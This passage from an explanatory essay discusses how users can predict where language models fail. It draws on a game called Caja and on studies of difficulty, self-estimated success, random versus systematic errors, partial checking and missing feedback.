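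They then repeated the 2023 user study with the same automatically generated rules, but this time measured whether people could tell when the model would fail. Twenty people judged 20 questions, learned the rules, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen people improved (p = 0.0009). No comparison group saw the questions twice without learning the rules. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other users.

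The results differed widely by subject. People's accuracy at foreseeing failure rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The researchers found that people had applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. Caja players don't have this difficulty, because everyone agrees whether an object is red. But two users who know the same rule about "questions that need several steps of reasoning" can disagree about which questions it covers.

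### Difficulty as a guide to errors

People use a task's difficulty to predict where a model will fail, without being taught to. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information. For each task, they found a measure that matched what people consider hard, such as the number of carried digits in a sum, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100.

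Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were partly right. This seems to conflict with the maths study by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which ChatGPT's success was almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans. The range of questions may explain the difference. A trend that is obvious over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one, and Dreyfuss and Raux used only school problems, while Zhou and colleagues included sums of up to 100 digits.

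However, the models also failed on very easy questions. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The only safe area was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Newer models were less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

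In Caja's terms, "fails on hard questions" was a short rule with two-sided errors, the kind players coped with worst. Whether the models are still usable depends on the stakes. A user can tolerate some errors in an area if the error rate is below her break-even rate, which was 20% in Caja but may be far below 1% for a drug dose.

Which errors a new version fixes also matters. Suppose half of 100 questions are hard, and a model gets 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong. At Caja's payoffs, the best policy is to override the model on the hard questions and accept its answers on the easy ones, which earns 100 cents. If a new version gets only 20% of the hard questions wrong and is no better on the easy ones, its accuracy rises from 65% to 85%. The best possible team score is still 100 cents, because accepting answers to hard questions only breaks even. Halving the errors on easy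 questions instead would have raised accuracy to only 67.5%, but the score to 150 cents.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are all several generations old, and their error rates are not evidence about the models of 2026. The calculation still applies to any model whose makers work mainly on the problems it can't yet solve, because it doesn't depend on those rates.

### Asking the model to predict its own success

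A user who can't predict where a model will fail could ask the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers gave models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. Every GPT, Claude and Llama model tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

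Li and Steyvers point out that developers can correct overconfidence more easily than weak separation. Predictions that are better than chance can still be barely useful.

The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its reasoning before estimating its chances. That would not be a drawback for a user. If a task is quick and inexpensive to try, the model may as well try it first and estimate its confidence afterwards, when it has more information. A forecast in advance is useful mainly when the attempt is slow or expensive, or when a failed attempt does damage.

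### Random errors and errors that only look random

Many language models include some randomness, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Zhou and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which a model fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". Both kinds look like bad luck to a user who pays no attention to wording, but the second depends on a feature of the request that she could see but doesn't think to check, much like the odd number of marines in StarCraft.

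A user can tell consistent errors from random ones by repeating the request. For example, two models might each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. One gets the same questions wrong every time, while the other has a 20% chance of error on every question, independently in each run. The table shows what a user would find.

| | Always wrong on the same questions | Wrong at random |
|---|---|---|
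| Wrong in one run | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong in both of two runs | 20% | 4% |
| Two runs disagree | 0% | 32% |
| Wrong by majority vote of five runs | 20% | 6% |
| Caja score over 100 questions, accepting only when two runs agree | 0 cents | 192 cents |

Real models fall between these extremes. If pᵢ is the chance of an error on question i, the expected share of questions that are wrong in both of two independent runs is

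average of pᵢ² = (average of pᵢ)² + variance of pᵢ.

The variance is zero when every question has the same chance of error, and it grows as errors concentrate on particular questions. A developer can run the model on a test set twice and compare the share of questions it gets wrong both times with the square of its overall error rate. If the share is much larger than the square, the errors depend on something in the questions, which a user might be able to learn. If the two are equal, there is no pattern to learn, and running the model again is the better remedy.

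By the same reasoning, a language model's inconsistency can help its user, who can repeat or reword a question and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Players in Caja got only one recommendation for each object, so they could not detect exceptions to the error pattern this way. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

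*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, a 2023 study, tried to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers gave three models the same prompts repeatedly and found both low accuracy and unstable answers. Instability alone limits accuracy. If a model answers "yes" to the same yes-or-no question seven times in ten, it can be right at most seven times. To remove this effect, the researchers kept only each model's most frequent answer for each sentence. Accuracy still differed sharply between the two kinds of sentence (p < 0.001). Some errors therefore depended on the type of sentence and would have remained however many times the prompts were repeated.

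Those models are long out of date. Zhou and colleagues, who used 15 natural wordings for each task, found that larger and more heavily trained models gave more stable answers, although some answers still changed with the wording at every level of difficulty. The trend may not hold for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete the same task in only about 82% of runs, and a user couldn't tell from the request which runs would fail.

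### Open-ended requests and partial checks

A Caja player with three visible features sees the same eight kinds of object repeatedly, so she can keep a tally for each. A person who uses a language model may never make the same request twice, so she has to decide which earlier requests resemble the new one. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that she will see no connection between most pairs of questions. When she does see a connection, it can mislead her. In one of their cases, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped and then failed at an almost identically worded problem.

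The frontier between what a model can and can't do is therefore jagged, which affects work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this in 2023 with management consultants who had access to GPT-4. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the consultants became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model.

A language model's user can often check part of an answer, for example by running the code or looking up a reference, whereas the Caja player must either accept an answer blindly or do the whole task. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, and a quick check catches 24 of those without rejecting any right ones. At Caja's payoffs, accepting all 100 answers would lose 200 cents, and overriding them all would earn nothing. Accepting only the 76 that pass the check would earn 184 cents, not counting the effort of checking.

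The user then most needs to know which errors get past her check. These may follow a different pattern from the model's errors as a whole. Zhou and colleagues found that people who reviewed the models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. A check that works well on easy questions and badly on hard ones would leave the remaining errors concentrated on the hard ones.

### Missing feedback and models that change

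Checking a model's answers also determines what people can learn about its failures. *MonitrLLM* (2026) analyses users' notes on how their own conversations with language models turned out. Users reported failures in 32.0% of coding and debugging requests, 11.8% of mathematical requests and 11.5% of requests for planning or advice. They reported none for career and workplace questions, but there were only 16 of those.

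Users may report more failures in coding than in advice because code that doesn't run fails visibly, while bad advice may go unnoticed. The reports therefore don't establish a simple error region with one condition, "coding". If users noticed every failure in coding and only 36% of the failures in advice, the true failure rate could be 32% for both. One user who asked for 25 reputable sources found only four of them useful, and *MonitrLLM* notes that people who accept such lists unchecked would never report a problem. A user who learns from her own experience faces the same distortion, so she will come to trust the model more where its errors are harder to see.

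Biswas and colleagues avoided this by showing the correct answer after every trial, even when the participant had let the AI answer. Participants still adjusted only half as much as they should have. They would presumably learn more slowly with feedback on only some answers.

What people learn about a model's weaknesses can also go out of date. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills in the school maths data and GPT-4o had one. Someone who had learned to avoid GPT-3.5 for those five and then switched to GPT-4o would be avoiding it for at least four skills that no longer counted as weak by the researchers' standard. The hot stove effect could make this habit last a long time, since people who stop using a model for some kind of problem don't get the chance to notice that it has improved.
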